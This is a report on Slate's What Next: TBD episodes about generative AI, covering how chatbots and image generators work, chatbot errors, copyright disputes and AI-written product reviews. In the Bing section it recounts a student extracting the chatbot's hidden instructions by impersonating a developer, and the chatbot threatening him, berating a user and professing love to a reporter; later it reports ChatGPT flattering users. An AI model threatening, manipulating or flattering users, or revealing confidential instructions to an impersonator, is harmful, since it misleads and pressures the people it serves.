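# Lizzie O'Leary's podcast What Next: TBD on ChatGPT and generative AI, 2022–2023

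## The podcast, its hosts and its episodes on generative AI

What Next: TBD is a podcast about technology and power from the online magazine Slate, regularly hosted by the journalist Lizzie O'Leary. It shares a feed with Slate's daily news podcast, What Next, and Slate bills it as a Friday and Sunday show. Between September 2022 and December 2023, it released at least twelve episodes on generative AI, software that produces new text, images or sound from patterns learned in large collections of existing work. During this period, the San Francisco company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and Microsoft launched a chatbot for its search engine Bing in February 2023. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who won his job back within five days.

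### The show and its hosts

Before joining Slate, O'Leary covered politics and economic policy for Bloomberg TV, became an aviation and regulation correspondent at CNN in 2012, and then hosted the public-radio program Marketplace Weekend until it ended in mid-2018. She had covered business and government rather than computing. Slate also emphasizes business when it markets the show, presenting her as "your guide to the tech industry" on *Business & Tech*, a page for advertisers. On air she calls the show "a show about technology, power, and how the future will be determined", according to a machine transcript on the podcast directory Podchaser.

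That transcript, of the 1 December 2023 episode, illustrates the format. The episode opens with a montage of news clips about ChatGPT. O'Leary then narrates over excerpts from her interview, and announces the theme and gives her name after about five minutes. After a break she fills in the background, and questions and answers take up most of the rest, with a second break in the middle. Some of the statements about OpenAI in that episode therefore come from O'Leary's narration, not from her guest's answers. The generative AI episodes mostly run between 18 and 34 minutes. Slate also published at least one of the interviews as an article, headlined "A.I. Doom Narratives Are Hiding What We Should Be Most Afraid Of". Belshaw reprinted extracts from it in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*.

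Henry Grabar, Seth Stevenson, Sonari Glinton and Mary C. Curtis stood in for O'Leary in 2021 and 2022, according to the show notes (the publisher's short episode descriptions) collected in Slate's *What Next*. Emily Peck, a co-host of the business podcast Slate Money, hosted two of the episodes most relevant to this report: Slate's *Let's Talk, Chatbots* (2022), which came out nine days after ChatGPT, and Slate's *Why A.I. Says the Darndest Things*, on the Bing chatbot, in February 2023.

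The host of some later episodes is harder to identify. Up to March 2023, the episode notes usually ended with a line naming the host, but Slate had dropped that line by the autumn. The notes for 1 December don't name a host, but O'Leary gives her name in the audio, so a missing line doesn't mean that someone else hosted.

### The episodes

AI was a familiar subject on the show before ChatGPT. In March 2021 O'Leary interviewed Karen Hao, then at MIT Technology Review, about why Facebook was not using its AI to contain hate and misinformation. Episodes in the first half of 2022 covered the failure of IBM's Watson in health care, software marketed to employers and schools as able to read emotions, and a deepfake (a fabricated but realistic video) of Ukraine's president. Most of these systems sorted or scored things that people had made, but from September 2022 the show turned to generative AI.

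The table lists the jobs the guests held at the time. The jobs for February and March 2023 come from Slate's *Explore every episode of the podcast What Next*, and those for November and December come from the listing in Slate's *What Next*. A dash means the identity of the guest or host is uncertain.

| Date | Episode | Guest | Guest's job | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2022 | Can A.I. Make Great Art? | — | — | — |
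| 9 December 2022 | Let's Talk, Chatbots | Alex Kantrowitz | Host of the Big Technology podcast | Emily Peck |
| 29 January 2023 | Did A.I. Write This Headline? | Will Oremus | Technology reporter, Washington Post | Lizzie O'Leary |
| 24 February 2023 | Why A.I. Says the Darndest Things | Drew Harwell | Technology reporter covering AI, Washington Post | Emily Peck |
| 12 March 2023 | Would You Let A.I. Date For You? | Heather Tal Murphy | Business and technology writer, Slate | Lizzie O'Leary |
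| 19 March 2023 | When A.I. Steals Your Voice | Pranshu Verma | Technology reporter, Washington Post | Lizzie O'Leary |
| 12 May 2023 | Who's Afraid of A.I.? | Meredith Whittaker | President, Signal Foundation | — |
| 3 November 2023 | Biden Goes After AI | Cecilia Kang | Technology and policy reporter, New York Times | — |
| 12 November 2023 | Will A.I. Take My Job? | Will Sommer | Media reporter, Washington Post | — |
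| 17 November 2023 | How Deepfake Porn Infected a School | Julie Jargon | Family and technology columnist, Wall Street Journal | — |
| 21 November 2023 | Inside OpenAI's Implosion | Mike Isaac | Technology reporter, New York Times | — |
| 1 December 2023 | A Moral War for A.I. | Karen Hao | Contributing writer, The Atlantic | Lizzie O'Leary |

Nine of the twelve episodes came out in two bursts, four between late January and mid-March 2023 and five in the four weeks from 3 November. Both bursts followed the news, and the episode on Altman's firing came out on a Tuesday, outside the show's normal days. Between the bursts, the show covered other subjects for long stretches. Its episode titles from around June and July 2023 include airport facial recognition and the social network Threads, but nothing on generative AI. The closest match in Slate's *What Next* for September and October is an episode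 on self-driving cars. Slate may have released other episodes on generative AI in the spring and late summer. Slate's *Who's Afraid of A.I.?* (2023) records that the team chose the May interview for its holiday re-runs at the end of the year.

Ten of the eleven known guests were journalists. At least six of them had been on the show before, but only Hao's earlier appearance was about AI. Harwell had talked about hackers and Donald Trump's social network, Oremus about the metaverse and Elon Musk's plans for Twitter, Kantrowitz about Musk, Isaac about Apple and Facebook, and Sommer about the far right. The producers seem to have gone first to technology reporters they already knew, which is ordinary for a twice-weekly news show.

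Whittaker, whose foundation oversees the encrypted messaging app Signal, is the exception. She spent 13 years at Google and left in 2019, according to *Intelligence as Concentration of Power* (Fritz, 2024). She also co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University and advised the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency. Meyer (2023) calls her a former Google AI researcher in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized—it's worse than that*. She is the only guest who had clearly worked on AI, though Hao may be a second, since Slate's notes describe her as a data scientist as well as a journalist.

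None of the eleven guests was working for OpenAI, Microsoft or Google when they appeared, and none was a practicing AI scientist. The radio show Science Friday, by contrast, put listeners' questions about generative AI to Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies it, in the week Google unveiled its chatbot Bard. Reporters are good sources on what companies did and what happened to the people affected, but Slate's listeners were mostly getting second-hand explanations of how the software works.

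### How a language model writes

Belshaw quotes Whittaker's definition of today's AI as "basically statistical systems that make predictions based on large amounts of data". A large language model, the kind of program underneath ChatGPT and the Bing chatbot, predicts the next piece of text.

The software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is an enormous formula that takes the sequence of tokens so far and calculates the probability that each token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands comes next. These probabilities depend on the formula's parameters, adjustable numbers that start out random. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model from which ChatGPT's first model descended, has 175 billion parameters.

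Training sets the parameters. A computer runs the formula on a passage from a book or a web page and finds the probability p that the formula gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is −log p (using the natural logarithm), which is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for 0.01. The computer then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens. The model learns a good deal of grammar and factual information without anyone typing it in, because both help in predicting text.

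The program writes text by repeating the same prediction. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.60, Sydney 0.30 and Melbourne 0.10. These numbers are invented and leave out every other token. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the whole formula again on the longer text to get the next token. It does this a few hundred times to write a paragraph.

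Developers can make the draw more or less random with a setting called temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, it squares the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then rescales them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so Sydney's chance drops from 30 percent to about 20 percent.

A model with only this training continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. OpenAI therefore gave ChatGPT a second round of training. People wrote example answers and ranked competing ones, and the company adjusted the model's parameters to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. This second round gave ChatGPT its helpful, even-tempered tone.

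### Why fluent text can be false

No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. In the invented example, the program writes "Sydney" three times in ten, and the false sentence is as grammatical as the true one. One mistake also tends to lead to more, because once "Sydney" is in the text, the formula takes it as input and the most likely continuations are ones that fit it, perhaps a remark about the harbor or about when the city became the seat of government. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false statement that a language model presents as fact.

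Lowering the temperature helps only when the true answer already has the highest probability. The training text may contain almost nothing about an obscure person or a minor court case, but the model still assigns probabilities, which will favor names, dates and titles that fit the usual pattern. Oremus told The New Republic about a law professor who asked ChatGPT for a list of lawyers who had sexually harassed someone. The output included citations as well as names. Citations are easy to fake this way because their format is so regular. The second round of training can make this worse if the people ranking answers prefer a confident guess to an admission of ignorance.

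Microsoft connected its chatbot to a search engine, which added passages from web pages to the text the model was continuing. This makes a correct answer more likely, but the model can still misstate what the pages contain. Slate's notes for the February 2023 episode describe a chatbot that "lies brazenly and confidently". The adverbs are fair, but "lies" is too strong, because lying requires an intention to deceive and a model can produce a false sentence from likely words without one.

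### From words to pictures

An image generator makes a picture from a written description. DALL-E 2, from OpenAI, and Stable Diffusion, from the company Stability AI and academic collaborators, both appeared in 2022 and both use a method called diffusion. (Midjourney, their main rival at the time, has published little about its design.)

The training material is a vast number of pictures with captions, gathered largely from the web. The computer takes a picture and mixes in random static, roughly according to the formula

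noisy picture = √a × original + √(1 − a) × static

where a is a number between 0 and 1. With a near 1 the picture is almost clean, and with a near 0 almost nothing of it is left. The model gets the noisy picture and the caption, and its task is to estimate the static. As with text, the computer measures the error and adjusts the parameters, over and over, at every level of noise. The caption enters as a list of numbers from a separate text model, which places descriptions with similar meanings close together.

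The program starts each new picture from random noise. The model uses the words of the request to estimate which part of the image is noise. The program then removes some of that estimated noise and repeats the step, typically a few dozen times. Broad shapes and colors settle first and fine detail last. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same words.

On its own, the model may follow the description only loosely. Many systems therefore make two estimates at each step, one with the description, E(words), and one without it, E(blank). They exaggerate the difference by using E(blank) + s × (E(words) − E(blank)), where s is a strength setting, often around 7. A higher s makes the picture match the request more closely, but with somewhat less variety. Stable Diffusion reduces computing time by doing all this on a compressed version of the image, which a final component expands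 to full size.

The training images affect the program's output only through its parameters, and the program never searches a library of pictures to paste parts together. The images' influence can be strong, however, and researchers have got Stable Diffusion to produce near-copies of some of them, especially ones that appeared many times in the training set.

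## ChatGPT's release and the Bing chatbot: two episodes hosted by Emily Peck

Peck's *Let's Talk, Chatbots* came out on 9 December 2022. More than a million people had signed up for ChatGPT in its first five days, and the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose called it "the best AI chatbot ever released to the general public" in *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT* (2022). By Peck's next chatbot episode, on 24 February 2023, Microsoft had put a more powerful model into its search engine and spent a week restricting it.

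### An introduction written by ChatGPT

Peck begins the December episode by reading an introduction, then reveals that ChatGPT wrote it. Her guest, Alex Kantrowitz, describes a similar experiment, in which he had the chatbot complete an article about its own release. A week earlier, Kantrowitz (2022) had told his newsletter's readers in *OpenAI's New ChatGPT Might Be The First Good Chatbot* that a chatbot that "meets the hype" had finally arrived after years of disappointing ones. He said it could help with code, essays, stories and decorating a living room, among other things, but had limits, "some quite annoying".

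The reveal works only if listeners believe the text is Peck's own, so it is a reasonable test of fluency. It provides very little evidence about accuracy, because a podcast introduction follows a standard format and needs few facts, and listeners have no chance to check the ones it contains. A single sample, chosen for broadcast, is also not enough to estimate an error rate.

Another problem with Kantrowitz's experiment is that the training text for ChatGPT's underlying model contained no reports of the chatbot's launch in late November 2022. According to OpenAI (2022), that model finished training early that year. ChatGPT also could not search the web then. Correct details about the release had to come from the part of the article that Kantrowitz supplied, from what OpenAI's later training taught the model about itself, or from how product launches usually go. The finished article could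 therefore contain invented details even if it read well.

An example in OpenAI's announcement shows that a fluent answer can be wrong. The company asked two models about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT, an older model related to ChatGPT, produced a cheerful paragraph about how excited he was to be there. ChatGPT's answer included the fact that Columbus died in 1506. Both answers are grammatical and easy to read, so a reader needs to know something about Columbus to tell which is accurate.

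People were already finding errors in ChatGPT's answers when Peck's episode came out. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* collects reports from that month, including one that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had banned ChatGPT's answers because so many were wrong. It also links to a math problem on which the chatbot chose the right method but got the algebra wrong. *ChatGPT proves that AI still has a racism problem* (Vock, 2022), published the day of the episode, described racist output. The invented harassment accusation that Oremus described to The New Republic named a real law professor, Jonathan Turley, and cited a Washington Post story that does not exist.

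OpenAI warned about "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers at the launch and gave three reasons why they were hard to prevent:

- The training that rewards good answers had no source of truth to check them against. ChatGPT learned to score well with a second model, which OpenAI had trained to predict the human rankings.
- Training the chatbot to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.
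- The example answers reflected what the human trainers knew, and not what the model knew. If a trainer writes down a date from memory and the model has no record of it, the model learns to supply a date anyway.

The trade-off between caution and error was still visible in 2025. That September, OpenAI published results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen for their difficulty. Its o4-mini model declined 1 percent of the questions, answered 24 percent correctly and got 75 percent wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent, answered 22 percent correctly and got 26 percent wrong. Of the questions each model did answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini got 46 percent right and o4-mini got 24 percent right. Everyday questions are easier, so error rates on them should be lower. But even a low rate means many wrong answers, because ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February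 2026, according to LIMSWiki.

### The errors in Microsoft's demonstration

Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 for a limited group of testers, with a waiting list for everyone else. In its launch post, Microsoft (2023) said Bing ran on an OpenAI model that was "more powerful than ChatGPT" and more accurate, and promised that the service "cites all its sources". In an April document, Microsoft (2023) identified the model as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March.

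At the launch, Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi asked the chatbot for the main points of a quarterly report from the clothing company Gap. The chatbot also compared Gap with a competitor, Lululemon. Independent researcher Dmitri Brereton checked the answers against the companies' reports and published the results in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (dkb.blog, 2023).

| Item | Chatbot's answer | Company's report |
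|---|---|---|
| Gap, adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Gap, adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Gap, adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 |
| Gap, sales forecast | Growth in the low double digits | Decline in the mid-single digits |
| Lululemon, gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon, operating margin | 20.7% | 19% |
| Lululemon, earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

Gap's report gives 37.4 percent as the unadjusted margin, which the chatbot mislabeled. The figures of 5.9 percent and $0.42 appear nowhere in the report. The chatbot's opening sentence on Gap's sales was correct, and Brereton thought this was probably because the chatbot had copied it directly.

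Brereton also made a mistake. He wrote that the chatbot had invented a cord for a cordless vacuum cleaner, then added a note that a corded version with the same name exists. But the chatbot had linked to a page about the cordless one. Gordon (2023) reported in *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* that CNN had found other answers whose cited sources did not contain the information. The citations could help only readers who followed them, and at first hardly anyone did. Microsoft's errors went largely unnoticed for about a week, whereas one wrong claim about a telescope in Google's demonstration of its chatbot Bard had wiped about $100 billion off the parent company's market value. Much like Peck's listeners in December, the audience at Microsoft's launch had well-written text and no easy way to check it.

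Microsoft replied that it expected mistakes during the preview. It later said it planned to give the model four times as much source material for questions about things like financial reports. Chatbots that search the web still make mistakes. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test in which journalists graded about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The answers came from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot, the successor to the Bing chatbot. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20 percent.

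### Threats, "Sydney" and the five-turn limit

Testers soon found behaviour odder than wrong numbers. On 12 February a Reddit user asked where the new Avatar film was showing, and the chatbot replied that the film would not come out until December 2022. Asked for the date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023, but a few messages later it changed the year to 2022. The user kept correcting it. Willison (2023) reproduces the exchange in *Bing*. The chatbot's replies grow steadily more hostile, accuse the user of being "wrong, confused, and rude", and end with a button for admitting the mistake.

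Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had obtained the Bing chatbot's hidden instructions by posing as an OpenAI developer. They included its internal name, Sydney, and an instruction to keep that name secret. Von Hagen then asked the chatbot which was more important, protecting its rules or not harming him. It replied that its rules were more important, called him a potential threat and wrote, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". It also threatened to report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. Von Hagen posted parts of the reply on 14 February.

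That night Roose talked to the chatbot for about two hours, a conversation he described a week later to the podcaster Derek Thompson (2023). He started by asking about its capabilities, then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a person that holds hidden desires. In its answers, the chatbot described stealing nuclear secrets and releasing a deadly virus. In roughly the last third of the conversation, now using the name Sydney, it repeatedly declared its love for him until he gave up.

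Microsoft published its first account of the problem on the evening of 15 February, and Roose's article followed the next morning, according to GeekWire. In *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft reported that 71 percent of testers' ratings of the AI answers were positive, but acknowledged that sessions of 15 or more questions could produce replies outside its "designed tone".

On 17 February Microsoft capped conversations at five turns, each a question and a reply, with a maximum of 50 turns a day. In another post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, it explained that most people found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. The chatbot also began to end conversations when users asked about its feelings or rules.

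Microsoft did not hold the chatbot back for long. The Associated Press (2023) reported on 22 February that the company was bringing it to its phone apps. On 24 February, the day of Peck's episode, Microsoft doubled the daily limit to 100. By 25 March it allowed 20 turns in a conversation and 200 a day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

Microsoft could have anticipated some of this. Willison (2023), in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, points to a public support thread in which a user reported very similar behavior on 23 November 2022, during quiet tests in India. He guesses that the message was so strange that nobody passed it on to the right team.

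### Why the chatbot behaved this way

Microsoft's post of 15 February gave two causes. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Mikhail Parakhin, a senior Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, gave Willison a more exact account. If a user sends rude or strange messages for many turns, the model can lose track of who wrote what and begin to predict the user's next message instead of a reply. This can easily happen because the model works by continuing text and receives the whole conversation as one document. Willison suggests that the hidden instructions at the top of that document may also have fallen outside the limited amount of text the model could take in.

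Conversation length is a good explanation for Roose's two-hour chat, but not for von Hagen's case. The reply to von Hagen opens with "Hello, this is Bing", a kind of greeting that the leaked instructions reserve for the start of a conversation. Much of the threat can be traced fairly easily to material already in the model's input. The chatbot had searched for his name and found his posts about the leak. His question weighed the rules against his safety, and the instructions described the rules as "confidential and permanent", a phrase that also appears in the reply. The remark about not harming him is followed directly by the instructions' procedure for harmful requests.

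Willison also suspected that Microsoft had skipped the training in which people rank answers and had relied on written instructions alone. ChatGPT had gone through that training and had produced nothing like this range of bizarre conversations in two and a half months. Parakhin later mentioned a "Prompt v96", so Microsoft was clearly revising its instructions a great deal. This doesn't confirm Willison's suspicion, because a company can use both methods on the same model.

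The day after Peck's episode, the Washington Post published Harwell's article on prompt engineers, people who specialize in phrasing requests so that AI systems give better results.

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thought the model had settled into a character. Internet text contains many recognizable types of people, and he saw in Sydney someone who "constantly feels disrespected". This would explain why strangers got such similar replies, which confusion about who is speaking does not. But the explanation is hard to test because almost any consistent tone would fit it. Thompson also observed, more usefully, that the chatbot tended to drop the character and return to its usual manner when he triggered a web search. This suggests the latest text in the conversation strongly influenced what it wrote, and that a page of search results makes a neutral reply more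 likely.

These explanations can all be partly right. The five-turn limit ended two-hour conversations, but Microsoft introduced its filters on personal questions at about the same time, so the calmer behavior afterwards can't show which cause mattered most.

### "Lies" and "manipulation"

In its notes introducing Harwell for the February episode, Slate describes a chatbot that lies and "has a penchant for manipulation", and asks about the "risks and rewards of letting bots loose on the world". The best example of lying is the argument over the Avatar film, in which the chatbot gave the right year and then denied it. A person who did that would probably be lying, but there is a simpler explanation for a program that predicts text. A date in February 2022 fits the chatbot's earlier statement about the film better than the true date does.

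The month before, Naked Capitalism (2023) had applied the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshitting to ChatGPT. For Frankfurt, a liar makes a statement he believes is false, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether it is true. The invented Gap figures fit the second category better. Willison goes further and writes that language models have no concept of truth, which is probably too strong. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell found in 2023 that a small program could often classify statements as true or false from a model's internal numbers. That finding alone doesn't show an intention to deceive.

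"Manipulation" is easier to defend, because the word can describe what a text does to its reader. Demands for an apology and declarations of love put pressure on people whether or not the chatbot means them. Roose knew how the software worked and still could not sleep afterwards. Thompson, who did not believe that Sydney was sentient, called his two hours with it "positively gripping". Slate's word "penchant" is harder to defend, because the famous screenshots came from people who were mostly trying to make the chatbot misbehave, and Thompson could not get the same results by repeating other users' prompts. But the Avatar argument began with an ordinary question about a film.

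By 2025 the more serious worry was that chatbots agreed with people too readily. In April OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their ideas. The company partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings. In August it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Microsoft had said something similar about Bing.

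Seven lawsuits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025. Four concern people who died by suicide, and in the other three the plaintiffs say ChatGPT drew them into delusions. These are allegations, and it will often be hard to separate a chatbot's influence from an existing illness. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had strengthened his paranoid beliefs about her.

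## Image generators, AI in company products and AI at work

The earliest of the twelve episodes, "Can A.I. Make Great Art?", came out on 9 September 2022, almost three months before ChatGPT. O'Leary seems to have hosted it, with Drew Harwell as her guest. A week later, she explained AI art as a guest on ICYMI, Slate's podcast about internet culture.

### The Colorado State Fair and the question of art

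A contest at the Colorado State Fair had just set off an argument about image generators. Jason Allen, who runs a tabletop game company, won the $300 first prize for digitally manipulated photography with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture of robed figures looking toward a bright light. He had made most of it with Midjourney. He told fair officials that he had used the program, but according to Smithsonian Magazine, neither judge knew that it used AI. Allen doesn't seem to have broken any rule, because the category allowed any use of digital technology in making or presenting a work.

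Science Friday reported that enthusiasts were delighted and artists mostly critical, partly because anyone could now make a picture in seconds. Allen, however, said he spent 80 hours on more than 900 versions, changing the wording each time, then used Photoshop to paint dark hair onto a figure that had come out without a head. The third-place winner, Jessica Hair, drew her entry by hand with a stylus in 15 hours. She didn't object to the result but wondered whether the AI met the fair's requirement that all art be made by Colorado residents.

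In 2023 the US Copyright Office refused to register Allen's picture because he would not give up his claim to the parts that Midjourney had generated. He said he had entered at least 624 prompts, or written requests, and he would have a strong claim to be the picture's author if authorship depended on hours of work. The office's position is that prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the result, and the random starting noise supports this. But a photographer doesn't control everything in the frame either, and picking one image out of 900 takes judgment. The office does allow people to register their own edits to a generated image.

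Dagny McKinley, one of the fair's judges, said that knowing about the AI would not have changed her decision, because Allen had an idea and carried it out. She and the Copyright Office could both be right, because she was judging a finished picture, while the office had to decide who had made it.

Museums and galleries have been cautious. According to *What AI Will Do to Art*, only Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst used machine learning among the 71 participants in the 2024 Whitney Biennial, a major survey of American art. A print from their project sold for nearly $100,000 the next year at Christie's first auction of AI art, and thousands of people signed an open letter condemning the sale.

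### Training on other people's pictures

Many artists objected less to the prize than to how companies had built the software. The training set for Stable Diffusion contained about 2 billion images from the web, including pictures from personal blogs and the art site DeviantArt. The developers had not asked the artists for permission, and users could request pictures in a particular artist's style. Allen answered that human artists also learn by studying other people's art.

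US judges have since disagreed about that comparison. The legal question is whether training counts as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, the federal judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was fair use. He likened the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. He did not excuse Anthropic for keeping a library of pirated books, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case.

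Two days after Alsup's decision, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors had offered too little evidence of lost sales. He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because no child can produce countless competing works. He thought such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its decision doesn't settle the artists' question.

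All three cases are about text. The illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI and Midjourney in January 2023, and in August 2024 a judge allowed their main copyright claims to proceed. Chhabria's reasoning may fit illustrators even better than novelists, because a client who wants a book cover in an illustrator's style can generate one instead of paying the illustrator. But the artists would still need evidence that they lost commissions.

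### Companies add AI to their products

O'Leary's episode with Will Oremus, *Did A.I. Write This Headline?*, came out on 29 January 2023. In the episode notes, Slate described companies and consumers as convinced that AI was ready for homes, electronics and industry, and asked, "What's the worst that can happen?" The notes don't name any companies, but the title's question obviously applied that month to CNET, a technology news site.

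Starting in November 2022, CNET published 77 financial explainers written with AI under the byline "CNET Money Staff". One of them stated that a $10,000 deposit earning 3 percent a year would earn $10,300 in the first year. The sentence reads well, but $10,300 is the total in the account, and the interest is $300. Bing made a similar mistake in Microsoft's demonstration a few weeks later, when it gave a correct margin figure the wrong label. CNET's editors reviewed all the articles and corrected 41 of them, though many of the corrections were small. Columbia Journalism Review reported that CNET's owner, Red Ventures, then paused the use of the software.

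Other publishers still went ahead with AI. BuzzFeed announced it would use OpenAI's software for quizzes and personalized content. The Arena Group, which published Sports Illustrated, was using AI for articles and story ideas, and its chief executive, Ross Levinsohn, said AI would support journalists and not replace them. In February, Arena's magazine Men's Journal published an AI-assisted article on low testosterone in which the physician Bradley Anawalt found 18 errors.

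Companies had several reasons to hurry:

- **Price.** OpenAI charged two cents per 1,000 tokens for its best text model. A 1,000-word article is about 1,300 tokens, so generating one cost less than three cents.
- **Investors.** BuzzFeed's shares more than doubled on the day of the news about OpenAI.
- **Competition.** Google's managers had reportedly declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December, and Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI six days before the episode.

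The price is misleading because it leaves out the cost of checking. An editor who verifies every figure in an article may save little time, and one who skips the checking risks publishing errors like CNET's.

Later in 2023, Oremus described on The New Republic's podcast what happened after he wrote about the harassment accusation that ChatGPT had invented against Jonathan Turley. A day or two after writing the article, he asked several chatbots about Turley again, and some repeated the accusation, citing his article or Turley's as the source. Oremus thought the language models had absorbed the articles debunking the story. But a model is unlikely to be retrained in two days, so the chatbots more likely found the articles through web search and misstated them.

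Oremus expected OpenAI to argue that a false answer does no harm until someone publishes it. A similar argument helped the company in May 2025, when a Georgia court dismissed a libel suit by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had invented an accusation of embezzlement against him, but the journalist who received it did not believe it.

A company that puts a chatbot on its website has less protection. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal did not establish whether the chatbot ran on a language model, but the same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that did.

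### The reviews at Reviewed

The third episode in this group, *Will A.I. Take My Job?* (12 November 2023), was about a dispute at Reviewed, a product-testing site owned by the newspaper company Gannett. Slate asked in the episode notes whether the site's unfamiliar new contributors were "people at all". The guest, Will Sommer, had covered the story for The Washington Post.

According to Sommer's report, staff noticed the articles on a Friday afternoon in October. The articles recommended products such as scuba masks and insulated tumblers, under bylines nobody in the newsroom recognized. Jaime Carrillo, a senior writer and union representative, called the text "gobbledygook" and complained that no one had tested the products.

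Some of the evidence was in the writing itself. The scuba article opened by mentioning "several important factors to consider", and the tumbler article opened with almost the same phrase. The union also ran some of the articles through detection software. *The next wave*, by Jimenez and Tumin, reported that one program, Winston AI, gave three of them a "zero percent human score". One of the three, a guide to portable trampolines, began by saying that the search for a good one "can be daunting".

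The scores are weaker evidence than they look. Detectors commonly measure how predictable a text is to a language model, for example by averaging −log p over all its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. But a stock sentence about daunting searches is predictable no matter who wrote it. OpenAI had withdrawn its own detector that July because of its low accuracy. In the company's tests, it had caught only 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. Weixin Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of essays by non-native English speakers, and AdVon Commerce, the marketing firm that supplied the articles, used some writers in developing countries.

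The bylines were more suspicious. Sommer's newspaper searched databases covering the towns where the writers claimed to live and could not confirm that several of the writers existed. "Breanna Miller" had also written reviews for newspapers owned by the McClatchy chain, with an identical biography. Several McClatchy bylines shared one email address, and messages to the writers' personal addresses bounced. This is good evidence that the writers were invented, but a person could still have written the reviews under those names.

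Gannett denied that AI had written the articles. Its spokeswoman, Lark-Marie Anton, said that freelancers hired by a marketing agency had produced them, and called the detectors' findings "unfounded". She accepted that the pages lacked proper labels and fell short of the site's standards. Gannett relied at least partly on an assurance from the agency. To show that the writers were real, Gannett pointed to one writer's LinkedIn profile, but he advertised his experience in "polishing AI generative text". The company removed the shopping page, restored it with a disclaimer that staff had not written the articles, and took it down again the same day, according to Poynter (2023).

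Two weeks after the episode, the news site Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had published similar reviews from AdVon under the names of invented writers. Arena fired Levinsohn shortly afterwards, though it did not give the reviews as the reason. In NPR's *AI-generated articles are permeating major news publications*, the Futurism reporter, Maggie Harrison Dupré, said that AdVon at first denied any use of AI in editorial content. She then obtained a training video in which a manager used AdVon's own software to generate a review, typing in only a headline and some product links. After that, AdVon said it used AI only when a publisher agreed.

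McClatchy removed AdVon's articles from its sites, including reviews of weightlifting belts that switched halfway through to describing fashion belts. A person could make that mistake once, but the same mistake in more than one review looks like a language model defaulting to the more common meaning of "belt". The video makes it likely that AI drafted at least some of the articles at Reviewed, but doesn't prove it, because the work it showed was for other publishers.

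### Whether AI took the jobs

Union members thought Gannett was using the articles against them. Staff had held a one-day strike a few weeks earlier, and the senior editor Alex Kane told Poynter that the timing was "no accident". According to Slate's notes, the articles appeared "right as the newsroom was negotiating with management", but talks on a first contract had not yet begun. The timing is suggestive, but AdVon appears to have produced articles for more than 150 publishers, most of which had no such dispute. Sales commissions are enough to explain why Gannett wanted more reviews, though it may also have welcomed the pressure on the union. Journalists at other Gannett newsrooms were seeking contract protections against AI, as Hollywood's writers had just done in their strike.

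Gannett announced in August 2024 that it would close Reviewed. NewsGuild, the parent union, said the decision followed months of union-busting and pointed to a week-long strike that July. According to Kennedy in *Gannett to lay off 74 employees in Mass*, the closure eliminated 74 jobs, and Gannett attributed it to changes in Google's search algorithms. That March, Google had announced penalties for sites that host outside articles mainly to exploit their own search ranking, a description that fits AdVon's business fairly well. It isn't clear whether those penalties hurt Reviewed.

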